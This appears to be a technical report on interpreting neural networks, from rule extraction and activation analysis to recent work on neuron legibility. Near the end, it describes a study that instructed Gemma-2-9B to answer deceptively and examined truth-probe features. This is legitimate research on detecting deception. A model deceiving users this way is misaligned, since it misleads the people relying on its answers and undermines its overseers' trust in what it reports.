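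The other 144 edible mushrooms activate unit 2, as many poisonous ones do. Band H of that unit, for example, contains mushrooms with narrow gills and a tapering stalk. The bruised ones smell of almond or anise, which marks them as edible, while the unbruised ones smell foul or musty. Unit 2 alone cannot separate the two groups, but band C of unit 0 contains only mushrooms that smell of almond or anise, so a mushroom in both bands must be edible. The other two exception rules also combine units 0 and 2. Each of the three covers 1.14 per cent of the edible mushrooms, and without them the default would still match the network on 98.2 per cent of all the descriptions.

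The formula for value units explains why inactive hidden units lead to the answer "edible". Dawson and Medler fixed all the biases at zero, so the output is

output = exp(−π(w₀h₀ + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃)²)

where h₀ to h₃ are the hidden units' activations and w₀ to w₃ are the output unit's weights. If all four activations are close to zero, the sum is too, and the output is close to 1. The default therefore comes from the fixed biases and the decision to code "edible" as 1. It does not depend on how common edible mushrooms were, and they made up only 52 per cent of the data. If Dawson and Medler had coded "poisonous" as 1, the same inactive units would have meant "poisonous".

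The formula also suggests how the exceptions work. A sum far from zero in either direction means "poisonous". If activity in unit 2 moves the sum away from zero, unit 0 has to move it back by about the same amount for the mushroom to count as edible. In the office door example, an escort similarly cancels the exception for a visitor and restores the default answer.

### Five questions with the same answers

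Dawson and Medler also gave their own algorithm, which classifies all the mushrooms correctly by asking up to five questions in order. Smell is enough for many of them, since almond or anise means edible and foul means poisonous. Some odourless mushrooms need all five questions, the last of which is about bruises. In this report's terms, the algorithm postpones any case that a question does not settle.

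The network gives the same answers but cannot follow the same steps, because its four hidden units all compute directly from the input and none can use another's result. It also groups the mushrooms differently. Band D of unit 0 contains some mushrooms that are edible because of their smell and others that are odourless and have to pass all five questions. Band B contains mushrooms nearly identical to the odourless ones in band D, but with bruises, so they pass four questions and fail the fifth.

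The band rules are better evidence about the network's procedure than the five questions. The output unit receives only the four hidden activations, so a combination of narrow bands that always leads to "edible" describes a real step in the computation. The lists of definite features are weaker evidence, because a feature that nearly all mushrooms have will be on the list for almost every band, whether or not the unit responds to it. Free gills and a white veil, for example, are on the lists for band H of unit 2 and the active bands of unit 3. An experimenter could find out which features matter by changing one at a time and checking whether the activation leaves its band.

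The network was trained on all 8,124 descriptions, so its perfect score doesn't show how it would classify a new mushroom. If a poisonous mushroom's only signs of poison were absent from the training data, and no hidden unit responded to its description, the output would be close to 1 and the network would classify it as edible, as it does ordinary edible mushrooms. This is an inference from the formula; Dawson and Medler did not report such a test. A hidden unit would probably stay inactive, because a value unit with a bias of zero exceeds half its maximum activation only when its sum is between about −0.47 and 0.47. But an unfamiliar feature could also move the sum into that range by chance, particularly if its weights still had their random starting values, as in Ling's experiment with unseen letters.

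### Are the bands symbols?

Berkeley used the logic network to address a dispute in cognitive science. In 1988 Paul Smolensky had proposed that networks work below the level of symbols. On this view, a traditional program represents a thing with one symbol, while a network uses the activity of many units, each only a "subsymbol". Berkeley argued that the difference may be smaller than people supposed. An activation of about 0.82 in unit 8 stands for "not both … and", and Vera and Simon define a symbol as anything that can stand for something. Touretzky and Pomerleau also required symbols to have "combinatorial power", and Berkeley accepted that the activations lack it. He did not choose between the definitions, but he thought the results made an initial case for calling networks symbolic systems.

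Dawson, who had helped to develop the method, replied with Piercey that Berkeley's conclusion was premature. They argued that the meaning of a single band is often hard to relate to the network's answer until the band is considered together with those of other units. They also pointed out that a researcher's interpretation of a band can differ from how the output units use it.

The mushroom network shows both problems. Band K of unit 2 contains both edible and poisonous mushrooms, so it doesn't clearly indicate either answer without unit 0. Band J contains only edible mushrooms, but it may still move the output towards "poisonous". Strong activity in unit 2 seems to do this for bands H and K. If it also does so for band J, the network classifies these mushrooms as edible only because unit 0 is also active. A rule list that used band J as a sign of edibility would then give the right answer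 for every mushroom in the data but misdescribe how the network works.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Reading one unit at a time is harder in large models because many MLP hidden units, usually called neurons, seem to respond to several unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

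The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, using the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which a rectifier turns into zero. If the first two are present together, their pairs add up and each of those two features scores only 0.5. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together, but neither stored number has a clear meaning by itself. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons could also respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

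Researchers who accepted this explanation often stopped reading neurons directly. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way.

### The argument that most neurons are legible

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the AI company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published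 circuit of this kind. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports his new explanation that a neuron that responded to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape they share.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the new model's were. When he made the model smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but did not start to combine unrelated ones. Earlier, researchers had also made neurons easier to interpret by changing the activation function in a transformer. The share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 to 60 per cent, although the change may have hidden other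 features.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an earlier model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

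He attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which the range of inputs a neuron responds to grows in small steps during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. This resembles how an exception can spread to new cases that share some of its features, but here the growth happens within one neuron.

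Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90 per cent figure, which depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the reader includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

Several researchers were unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the field can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's objection is compatible with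 Cammarata's main claim, since most neurons could be legible even though researchers have explained very little of what they do together.

### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off, for each token, the 92.2 per cent of expert neurons with the weakest activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent.

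They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. A judge model that read a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description only has to identify the right topic to pass. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The replacement undid 73 per cent of the damage they considered repairable.

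Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. This weakens one reason for training an autoencoder as a second network.

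The main challenge to the sparsity result concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-expert models. Goodfire's researchers had left an always-active "shared expert" untouched in the model they tested, and they kept about 18 per cent of neurons when those in the shared expert are counted. These results show that large models use many neurons at once, but they do not show that the neurons are hard to read. As of late November, inneratom-ai had not tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one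 main job.

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in response to prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention that name. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. Dawson and Piercey had made a similar distinction between what a band means to an observer and what it means to the output units. In the mushroom network, that distinction showed that the obvious label was misleading, while here it makes the neuron easier to understand.

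Superposition may also exist in some parts of a transformer and not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which needs to compress much more than the neurons do. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, a neuron could be readable even when the residual stream it takes its input from is hard to read.

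Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, researchers would still have to work out how they combine. Dawson and Medler found their exception rules only by combining bands from two units, and their network had just four units. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. For a token that needs 286,000 neurons, a rule listing the state of each one would be far too long to read, so researchers would have to find the few that determine a particular answer.

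Rare exceptions are even harder to identify, because the strongest results concern strong activations and average loss. An average rise in loss of 2.9 per cent could hide a much larger rise on a few unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" role, which a study of typical inputs could easily miss. Weak activations can matter too. In Berkeley's logic network, unit 8 had average activations of 0.03 for "or" and 0.11 for "if … then", so treating both as zero would have removed the difference between them.

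## Why clustering hidden activity can misplace the exceptions

Activity bands describe one hidden unit at a time, whereas clustering uses all the units together. If a network has 300 hidden units, their activations for each input can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 300-dimensional space. Inputs that the network handles alike should lie close together, so grouping nearby points might reveal its rules. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria tried this and several alternatives on a network that reads English words aloud. Most of the methods misplaced the exceptions, although the network pronounced all of them correctly.

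### The reading network

The network is a version of NETtalk, a 1987 program that turns letters into speech sounds. It processes a word one letter at a time, with the current letter in the middle of a 13-letter window so that the network can use the letters on either side. Two sets of 38 output units indicate the sound or sounds the letter makes, if any. The network has 300 sigmoid hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needs. Bullinaria chose this many because he was also studying reading disorders caused by brain damage and wanted a network that could lose a few units without failing.

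Bullinaria (1994) reports in *Representation, Learning, Generalization and Damage in Neural Network Models of Reading Aloud* that the network learned all 2,998 one-syllable words in its training data, including the irregular ones. It also pronounced 98.8 per cent of 166 invented words acceptably. A pronunciation counted as acceptable if it followed real words with the same spelling pattern, so "hove" could rhyme with "cove", "love" or "move".

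The letter "i" has a default hierarchy. It is short in most one-syllable words, such as "tint", but a final "e" or the ending "-ind" makes it long, as in "gibe" and "grind". "Pint" is an exception to the short default, and "give" is an exception to the final-"e" rule. Bullinaria describes an exception word as a powerful rule that applies to one word and overrides all the others. To watch this happen, he gave the network a few letters of "pint" or "give" and then added the rest. At first the network produced the regular vowel. The error grew with each added letter until the network produced the irregular vowel instead.

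The training words do not always determine which rule overrides which. Of the 17 that end in "-ead", six rhyme with "bead" and 11 with "head". Many different rule hierarchies get all 17 right, so two networks can give different answers for a new word with the same ending.

Bullinaria also trained a version without hidden units. It correctly pronounced every word in a sample of regular words, but only 31 per cent of the exception words, so the hidden layer is the natural place to look for the exceptions.

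### Clustering by distance

Hierarchical cluster analysis joins the closest points into small groups, then joins the closest groups into larger ones. Bullinaria used ordinary straight-line distance:

d² = (h₁ − h₁′)² + (h₂ − h₂′)² + … + (h₃₀₀ − h₃₀₀′)²

where h and h′ are the hidden activations for two inputs. He first averaged the activations for each of the 65 main pairings of a letter with a sound. The clusters made sense, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups.

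He then clustered 72 individual words containing "i". They split into a long-vowel group and a short-vowel group, but "pint" was next to "tint", "give" was next to "gibe", and the whole "-ind" family was in the short-vowel group. Someone who saw only this diagram would conclude that the network had learned the final-"e" rule and missed its exceptions.

"Pint" and "tint" share three of their four letters, so they have similar effects on most hidden units. The network can still tell them apart if the few units that respond differently have enough influence on the output. Distance counts every unit equally, whereas the output weights do not. Suppose there were only three hidden units, and the output unit for the long vowel computed h₁ + h₂ + 10h₃ − 6:

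| Word | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score for the long vowel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tint | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.2 |
| pint | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| pine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

The hidden activity for "pint" is 0.8 away from that for "tint" and 1.13 away from that for "pine", so clustering groups "pint" with "tint". But the output unit correctly gives "pint" the same vowel as "pine", because it weights the third hidden unit ten times as heavily as either of the others.

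In the real network, the distances were also too similar to support firm groups. Among the "i" words they averaged 3.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. Even in a network trained with just 30 hidden units, the exceptions still fell into the wrong clusters.

### Principal components and scaling

Principal component analysis gives a simpler picture by finding the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but again put "give" and the "-ind" words in the wrong place. The first three components covered only 24 per cent of the variation in the 300-unit network and 38 per cent in the 30-unit one, so the plot left out most of what distinguished one word from another.

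A more recent experiment shows that a network can compute a property reliably even when that property accounts for very little of the variation in its hidden activity. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one a simple weighted sum and the other a complicated combination. The network got both right on new data, but the simple property accounted for more than half of the variation in its last hidden layer and the complicated one for about 5 per cent. The leading components therefore showed clear clusters for the simple property and almost no sign of the complicated one.

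The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn the easy property first. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard property first. They also report a similar bias towards properties that are common in the data. An exception is usually both rare and complicated, so both biases put it at a disadvantage.

Multidimensional scaling also produces a flat picture, by moving points on a plane until the ranking of the distances between them matches the ranking in the full space as closely as possible. For the individual words, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the first two principal components. The exceptions moved to the edges of their clusters but stayed in the wrong ones. A perfect match would not have helped, because the method aims to preserve the distances, and those distances were what put "pint" with "tint".

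### Directions that separate random groups

Unlike clustering, principal components and scaling, discriminant analysis uses the network's answers. The researcher labels each word as having the long or the short vowel, and the method finds the direction that best separates the two groups. A word's projection onto a direction v is a weighted sum of its activations, v₁h₁ + … + v₃₀₀h₃₀₀. The method chooses v to maximise the ratio B/S, where S is the total spread of the projected words and B is the part of that spread that comes from the difference between the groups' averages. A ratio of 1 means that all the words within each group project to the same point.

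With 160 words, Bullinaria got a ratio of 1.0000 both for the true groups and for groups assigned at random. With all 511 examples of the two vowels in the training data, the ratio was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random groups, which overlapped. But the direction still failed on words and non-words from outside the training data, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

He therefore generated 14,766 words and non-words to determine the direction more precisely. The ratio fell to 0.83 and the two groups overlapped heavily, with "give" and "pint" among the worst cases. Adjusting the direction step by step put every item on the correct side, but the items closest to the dividing line were not the ones on which the network's output was close. The same procedure also separated the training words when they were assigned to groups at random.

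Geometry explains this last result. A flat boundary can almost always separate a random split of 511 points in 300 dimensions, provided the points have no special arrangement. The chance falls to about one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and in 30 dimensions a random split of 511 points is practically never separable. As expected, with 30 hidden units the procedure could still separate the true groups but not the random ones. Chance cannot explain a boundary that correctly divides 14,766 items in 300 dimensions, so that direction did reflect something the network had learned, but it was not the direction the output units used.

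Spare hidden units thus make it easy to find a direction that fits the examples but means little. Larger models have the same problem. Thavarasa and Sukumar's word-choosing directions, for example, worked for "dog" and "cat" but not for "fox" and "owl".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a more general warning. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports that a simple classifier, given the activations of a language model whose weights were all random, could predict with some success whether film-review sentences were positive or negative. It recommends repeating any analysis on a randomised copy of the network, which tests whether a pattern depends on training. This complements Bullinaria's check, which uses random groups to test whether a method can find a pattern in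 anything.

### Projecting onto the output weights

A network with one hidden layer already contains the directions that matter, in its output weights. For each speech sound p, Bullinaria projected the hidden activations onto the weights of that sound's output unit:

zₚ = w₁ₚh₁ + w₂ₚh₂ + … + w₃₀₀ₚh₃₀₀ + bₚ

The value z is the output unit's sum before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the sound with the largest z also has the largest output. A correctly pronounced word has a positive z for the right sound and a negative z for the others, so "pint" can be on the wrong side only if the network mispronounces it. The 38 directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average angle of 84 degrees, so a plot of any two shows fairly accurately how the network separates those sounds.

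For the long and short "i", the ratio B/S along the network's own direction was 0.72, lower than the ratio achieved by discriminant analysis. Packing each group more tightly would barely have reduced the training error, because a sum of 5 already gives an output of 0.993, and raising it to 20 changes the output by less than 0.01. The network can separate the groups by placing them on opposite sides of a boundary, whereas discriminant analysis also favors compact groups.

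Bullinaria also measured the angle between each of the other directions and the network's own, where 0 degrees means perfect agreement and 90 means no relation. In the 300-unit network, the angle was 113 degrees for discriminant analysis and 63 for the adjusted direction, which classified all 14,766 items correctly. In the 30-unit network, the angles were 24 and 3 degrees.

The projection is accurate because it is the network's answer before the final step. For the same reason, it does not show which letters make "pint" an exception. Where a word falls on the projection shows how clearly the network decides that case.

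### Exceptions near the boundary

In the plot for the two "i" sounds, the words nearest the dividing line were mostly exceptions, such as "pint", regular words that resemble exceptions, such as "hive" (which looks like "give"), and words with two pronunciations, such as "wind".

The exceptions lie near the boundary because of how the words move during training. At the start, small random weights leave every hidden unit near 0.5, so all the words lie close together. Each word then moves towards the region for its own sound. Regular words pull one another along, while "pint" is pulled towards its region by its own examples and away from it by "tint", "mint" and "hint". The exceptions cross the boundary last and do not get far beyond it. Bullinaria cautions against reading these paths too literally, since the output weights that define the plot also change during training.

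The learning curves show the same delay, as expected when regular words supply most of the gradient. Bullinaria trained a version with 120 hidden units in rounds that each used about a quarter of the words. After eight rounds, the network pronounced 85 per cent of regular words and 8 per cent of exceptions correctly. After 16, the figures were 96 and 15 per cent. Performance on non-words peaked after about 30 rounds, and learning the exceptions took most of the remaining 500.

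In the earliest versions, many exceptions never crossed at all. Training stalled with 93 per cent of regular words correct and 45 per cent of irregular ones. The cause was the error formula, in which the gradient for an output a with target y is proportional to

(a − y)·a·(1 − a)

If the regular rule has pushed an output to 0.99 when it should be 0, the factor a(1 − a) is only about 0.01, so the correction is tiny even though the error is almost as large as it can be. Adding 0.1 to that factor fixed the problem.

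A damaged network also loses its exceptions first. The simplest damage multiplies every weight and bias by the same number γ, between 0 and 1. In the output layer this changes nothing important, because it shrinks all the competing sums by the same proportion. In the hidden layer it pulls every activation towards 0.5. A unit with a sum of 4 has an activation of 0.98, which falls to 0.88 when γ is 0.5 and to 0.60 when γ is 0.1.

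As the activations shrink towards 0.5, the words in the plot move in roughly parallel lines, so the words that start nearest the boundary cross it first. Bullinaria found that light damage mainly affected uncommon exception words, and that most errors were regularisations, such as pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "tint". People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake.

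Bullinaria, in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, compared six kinds of damage. The damage also affected exceptions most when he subtracted a constant amount from the size of each weight, added random noise, removed connections or removed hidden units. Only capping the size of the weights gave a different result. It moved words by very uneven amounts and did not affect exceptions more than regular words.

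This matters for recovering rules as well as for modelling dyslexia. Rounding or pruning a network's weights to make them easier to read also damages the network, and may remove the exceptions while leaving the default intact.

### Contribution analysis

Output weights can also show how much each hidden unit matters for a particular answer. Sanger introduced this method, contribution analysis, in 1989. The contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit is

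c = w·h·t

where w is the weight between them, h is the hidden unit's activation, and t is 1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain, neither the weight nor the activation is enough by itself, because a large weight has little effect if the unit is barely active, and a very active unit has little effect through a small weight.

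In the three-unit example above, the contributions to the long-vowel output for "pint" are 0.9, 0.9 and 9, so the third unit is mainly responsible for this exception. For "tint", where the output should be off, the contributions are −0.9, −0.9 and −1. All three units lower the output slightly, and the bias of −6, which supplies the default, keeps it off.

Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. He calculated the contributions for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then ran a principal component analysis on the results for one output unit or one hidden unit at a time. Shultz and Elman point out that the network has no access to the correct answer when it processes an input, and that multiplying by t can hide part of how it works. In their test, doing so obscured how the network distinguished two interlocking spirals. Leaving t out avoids this, but the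 contributions then no longer show whether a unit helps or hinders.

Bullinaria used the sign of the network's own total, bias included, in place of the correct answer, and divided each unit's contribution by that total. If the ratio is above 1, removing that unit reverses the total's sign. For "pint", the third unit's ratio is 9/4.8, or about 1.9, and removing the unit changes the total from 4.8 to −4.2. Words near the boundary have small totals, so the same contribution matters more for them than for regular words.

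In a simpler task, every input depended on at least one such decisive contribution when the network had as few hidden units as possible, but no input did when it had more than about 150. An experimenter who removes one unit at a time from a large network may therefore find none whose removal makes the network treat "pint" as a regular word, even though the intact network treats it as an exception.

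### Readable information that a model does not use

In a network with many layers, only the last hidden layer connects directly to the output, so we can learn less about earlier layers from the output weights. Researchers often train a probe instead, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations. Like discriminant analysis, a probe can find a direction that separates the examples even if later layers don't use it.

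Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this on a 12-layer transformer that counts shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches, keeps a row of activations for each, and produces its answer from one additional position. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations of a patch containing a shape with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

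The result for the last layer was inevitable, since no later layer uses the patches. More surprisingly, the patches in the middle layers affected the answer even though the probe could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe therefore does not show that a layer is irrelevant.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less complete mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer's activity into features, then ranked the features first by how closely each matched the direction of a truth probe, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". This sensitivity is the nearest thing a deep network has to an output weight. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

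Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. The 13 per cent figure is partly a result of selection, because Tiwari and colleagues chose those features for their likely effect on the answer. A more informative result is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed the model's answer less than half as often.

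## Turning weights into logical rules

Recorded activations describe only the inputs a researcher has tried, while the weights determine the network's answer to every possible input, including exceptions that never appear in the data. Researchers have therefore tried since the late 1980s to extract rules from the weights.

### Combinations that switch a unit on

The simplest method searches through subsets of a unit's incoming connections for combinations of inputs that are certain to switch the unit on. It treats every unit as either on (activation near 1) or off (activation near 0). *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) calls this the subset method.

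Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 from each of the inputs B, C and D, a weight of −2 from E, and a bias of −3. It switches on when the weighted inputs add up to more than 3. B and C together contribute 4, but E could reduce this to 2, so B and C are enough only if E is off. B, C and D contribute 6, which is enough whatever E does. The search finds four rules for switching the unit on:

- B, C and D
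- B and C, but not E
- B and D, but not E
- C and D, but not E

It also finds "B, C and D, but not E", which it drops because the first rule already covers that case.

These rules describe the unit exactly, but the method soon becomes impractical. A unit with *k* inputs has 2ᵏ subsets of connections, which is 16 for four inputs and about a million for 20. A cleverer search doesn't solve the problem, because there can be too many rules to list. If a unit has 20 equal weights and needs at least ten of its inputs to be on, it has 184,756 rules, none of them redundant.

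Practical versions therefore set limits. In 1988, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. Limiting the number of conditions is particularly bad for finding exceptions, because they have more conditions than the rules they override.

Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules instead. Their version first finds sets of positive weights that can switch the unit on, then looks for negative weights that would switch it off. In the example, it would start with "B and C" and then find that E cancels them. This gives "B and C, unless E", which is a default with an exception. But the method produced more than 300 rules for each of the two real tasks they studied, and a list that long makes most of the structure hard to see.

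### At least M of N

The four rules above are equivalent to a single rule requiring at least three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" to hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that the subset method often produced groups of rules like this, so they designed a method that looks for "at least M of these N" rules directly. Such a rule is an ordinary "and" when M equals N and an "or" when M is 1.

Their method needs a network that began as a set of rules. A program called KBANN turns an expert's rough rules into a network, with a unit for each conclusion, and adds weak connections that training can strengthen. Each hidden unit therefore starts with a known meaning, and the method assumes that training doesn't change it much.

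An earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates the method with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G. The weights from A, C and F are close to 6, the other four are close to 1, and the unit switches on when the sum exceeds 10.9. The method has six steps:

1. **Group similar weights.** The program merges the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This gives one group with A, C and F and another with B, D, E and G.
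2. **Average each group.** Every weight in the first group becomes 6.1, and every weight in the second becomes 1.1.
3. **Drop groups that do not matter.** If two of A, C and F are on, the sum is at least 12.2, which is already enough. If only one is on, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too little. The second group never affects the result, so the program removes it.
4. **Retune the biases.** The first three steps can change when a unit switches on, so the program trains the biases again while keeping the weights fixed. This example needs no correction.
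5. **Write out the rule.** The unit is on if 6.1 times the number of active inputs among A, C and F is more than 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** The unit is on if at least two of A, C and F are on.

The last step can produce several rules. For example, suppose a unit needs a total above 10, and each of B, C, D and E adds 5.1 while each of X, Y and Z adds 3.5. The unit switches on with any two of B, C, D and E, with one of them and two of X, Y and Z, or with all of X, Y and Z. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the program leaves it as a weighted sum.

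The method is most likely to lose an exception in step 3. When arithmetic alone cannot rule a group out, the program sets the group's contribution to zero on each training example and checks whether this switches the unit on or off. It removes any group that never makes a difference. A group that matters only for a case missing from the training data is therefore lost, although the network would still respond to that case.

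Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein, in 1,000 sequences. The experts' original rules classified 50 per cent of the promoter examples and 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples correctly, mostly by labelling examples as negative, and recognised none of the promoters. The rules extracted after training were about as accurate on new examples as the networks they came from, while those from the subset method were clearly less accurate.

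The table shows how often the rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples.

| Percentage agreement with the network | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N rules, all examples | 99 | 93 |
| Subset rules, all examples | 87 | 86 |
| M-of-N rules, when the network was wrong | 10 | 31 |
| Subset rules, when the network was wrong | 24 | 38 |

The M-of-N rules usually agree with the network, but they rarely reproduce its mistakes. Towell and Shavlik think extraction removes accidental patterns the network has learned from individual examples. This makes the rules better classifiers, but they describe the network less faithfully in the rare cases where it departs from its general pattern. Extraction could also remove a genuine exception that depends on a few small weights.

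Some exceptions did survive. In one of the promoter rules, at least two of three positions must hold a preferred base (one of the four chemical letters of DNA), and none of the three may hold an excluded one. Two preferred bases are normally enough, but an excluded base in the remaining position makes the rule fail.

M-of-N rules can also express some exceptions compactly. In the second of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests for learning programs, the right answer is "yes" if exactly two of six features have their first value. This takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each, but only two rules with M-of-N conditions, a default ("at least two, yes") and an exception ("at least three, no"). Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 deliberately faulty versions of this rule. For seven of these versions, the network could not learn even its training examples. Whenever the extracted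 rules classified every case correctly, they also matched the intended rule. They usually reached this accuracy with fewer training examples than the network needed.

### Weight templates

Another approach compares a unit's weights with the ideal weights for each possible rule, which Alexander and Mozer call templates in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. Their method doesn't need a network that was built from rules, and it can find the closest template without any training examples.

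The method codes each input as 1 (on) or −1 (off). The template for "at least *n* of these *m* conditions" gives each relevant input a weight of *p*, or −*p* if the condition requires the input to be off. All other weights are zero, and the bias is (1 + *m* − 2*n*)·*p*. For each template, the method finds the value of *p* that brings it closest to the real weights, then keeps the template with the smallest remaining distance.

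Suppose a unit has weights of 5, 4 and 0.5 and a bias of −4. The template for "both of the first two inputs" has weights *p*, *p* and 0 and a bias of −*p*. The closest fit, at *p* = 4.33, leaves a squared distance of 0.92, or 1.6 per cent of the sum of the squares of the unit's weights and bias. The template for "all three inputs" leaves 24 per cent, so the method chooses "both of the first two inputs".

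A unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible rules of this kind, and one with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion. But for each choice of *n* and *m*, only the template that uses the *m* largest weights can be the best, and its bias cannot have the opposite sign from the unit's bias. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for 20.

Alexander and Mozer trained networks to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The most frequently extracted rule predicts "Democrat" if the member's vote on freezing physicians' fees went a particular way, or if at least five of six other votes did. The extracted rules classified 95.9 per cent of new members correctly, and the networks 95.7 per cent. The rules and the networks could still have disagreed on as many as 8.4 per cent of members if they made mistakes on different ones.

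On the promoter problem, a single rule requiring five bases from a list was right 87.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.2 per cent for the network. Alexander and Mozer report that Towell and Shavlik's longer rules were right 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

Simple templates cannot represent a unit that ranks its tests, because they give every relevant input a weight of the same size. Alexander and Mozer therefore added templates with one condition nested inside another, which can express the office door's rule, "no alarm, and either an escort or not a visitor". A fourth alternating test would need another level of nesting. They noted that a single unit can compute such a rule, but they had not yet tried to extract one.

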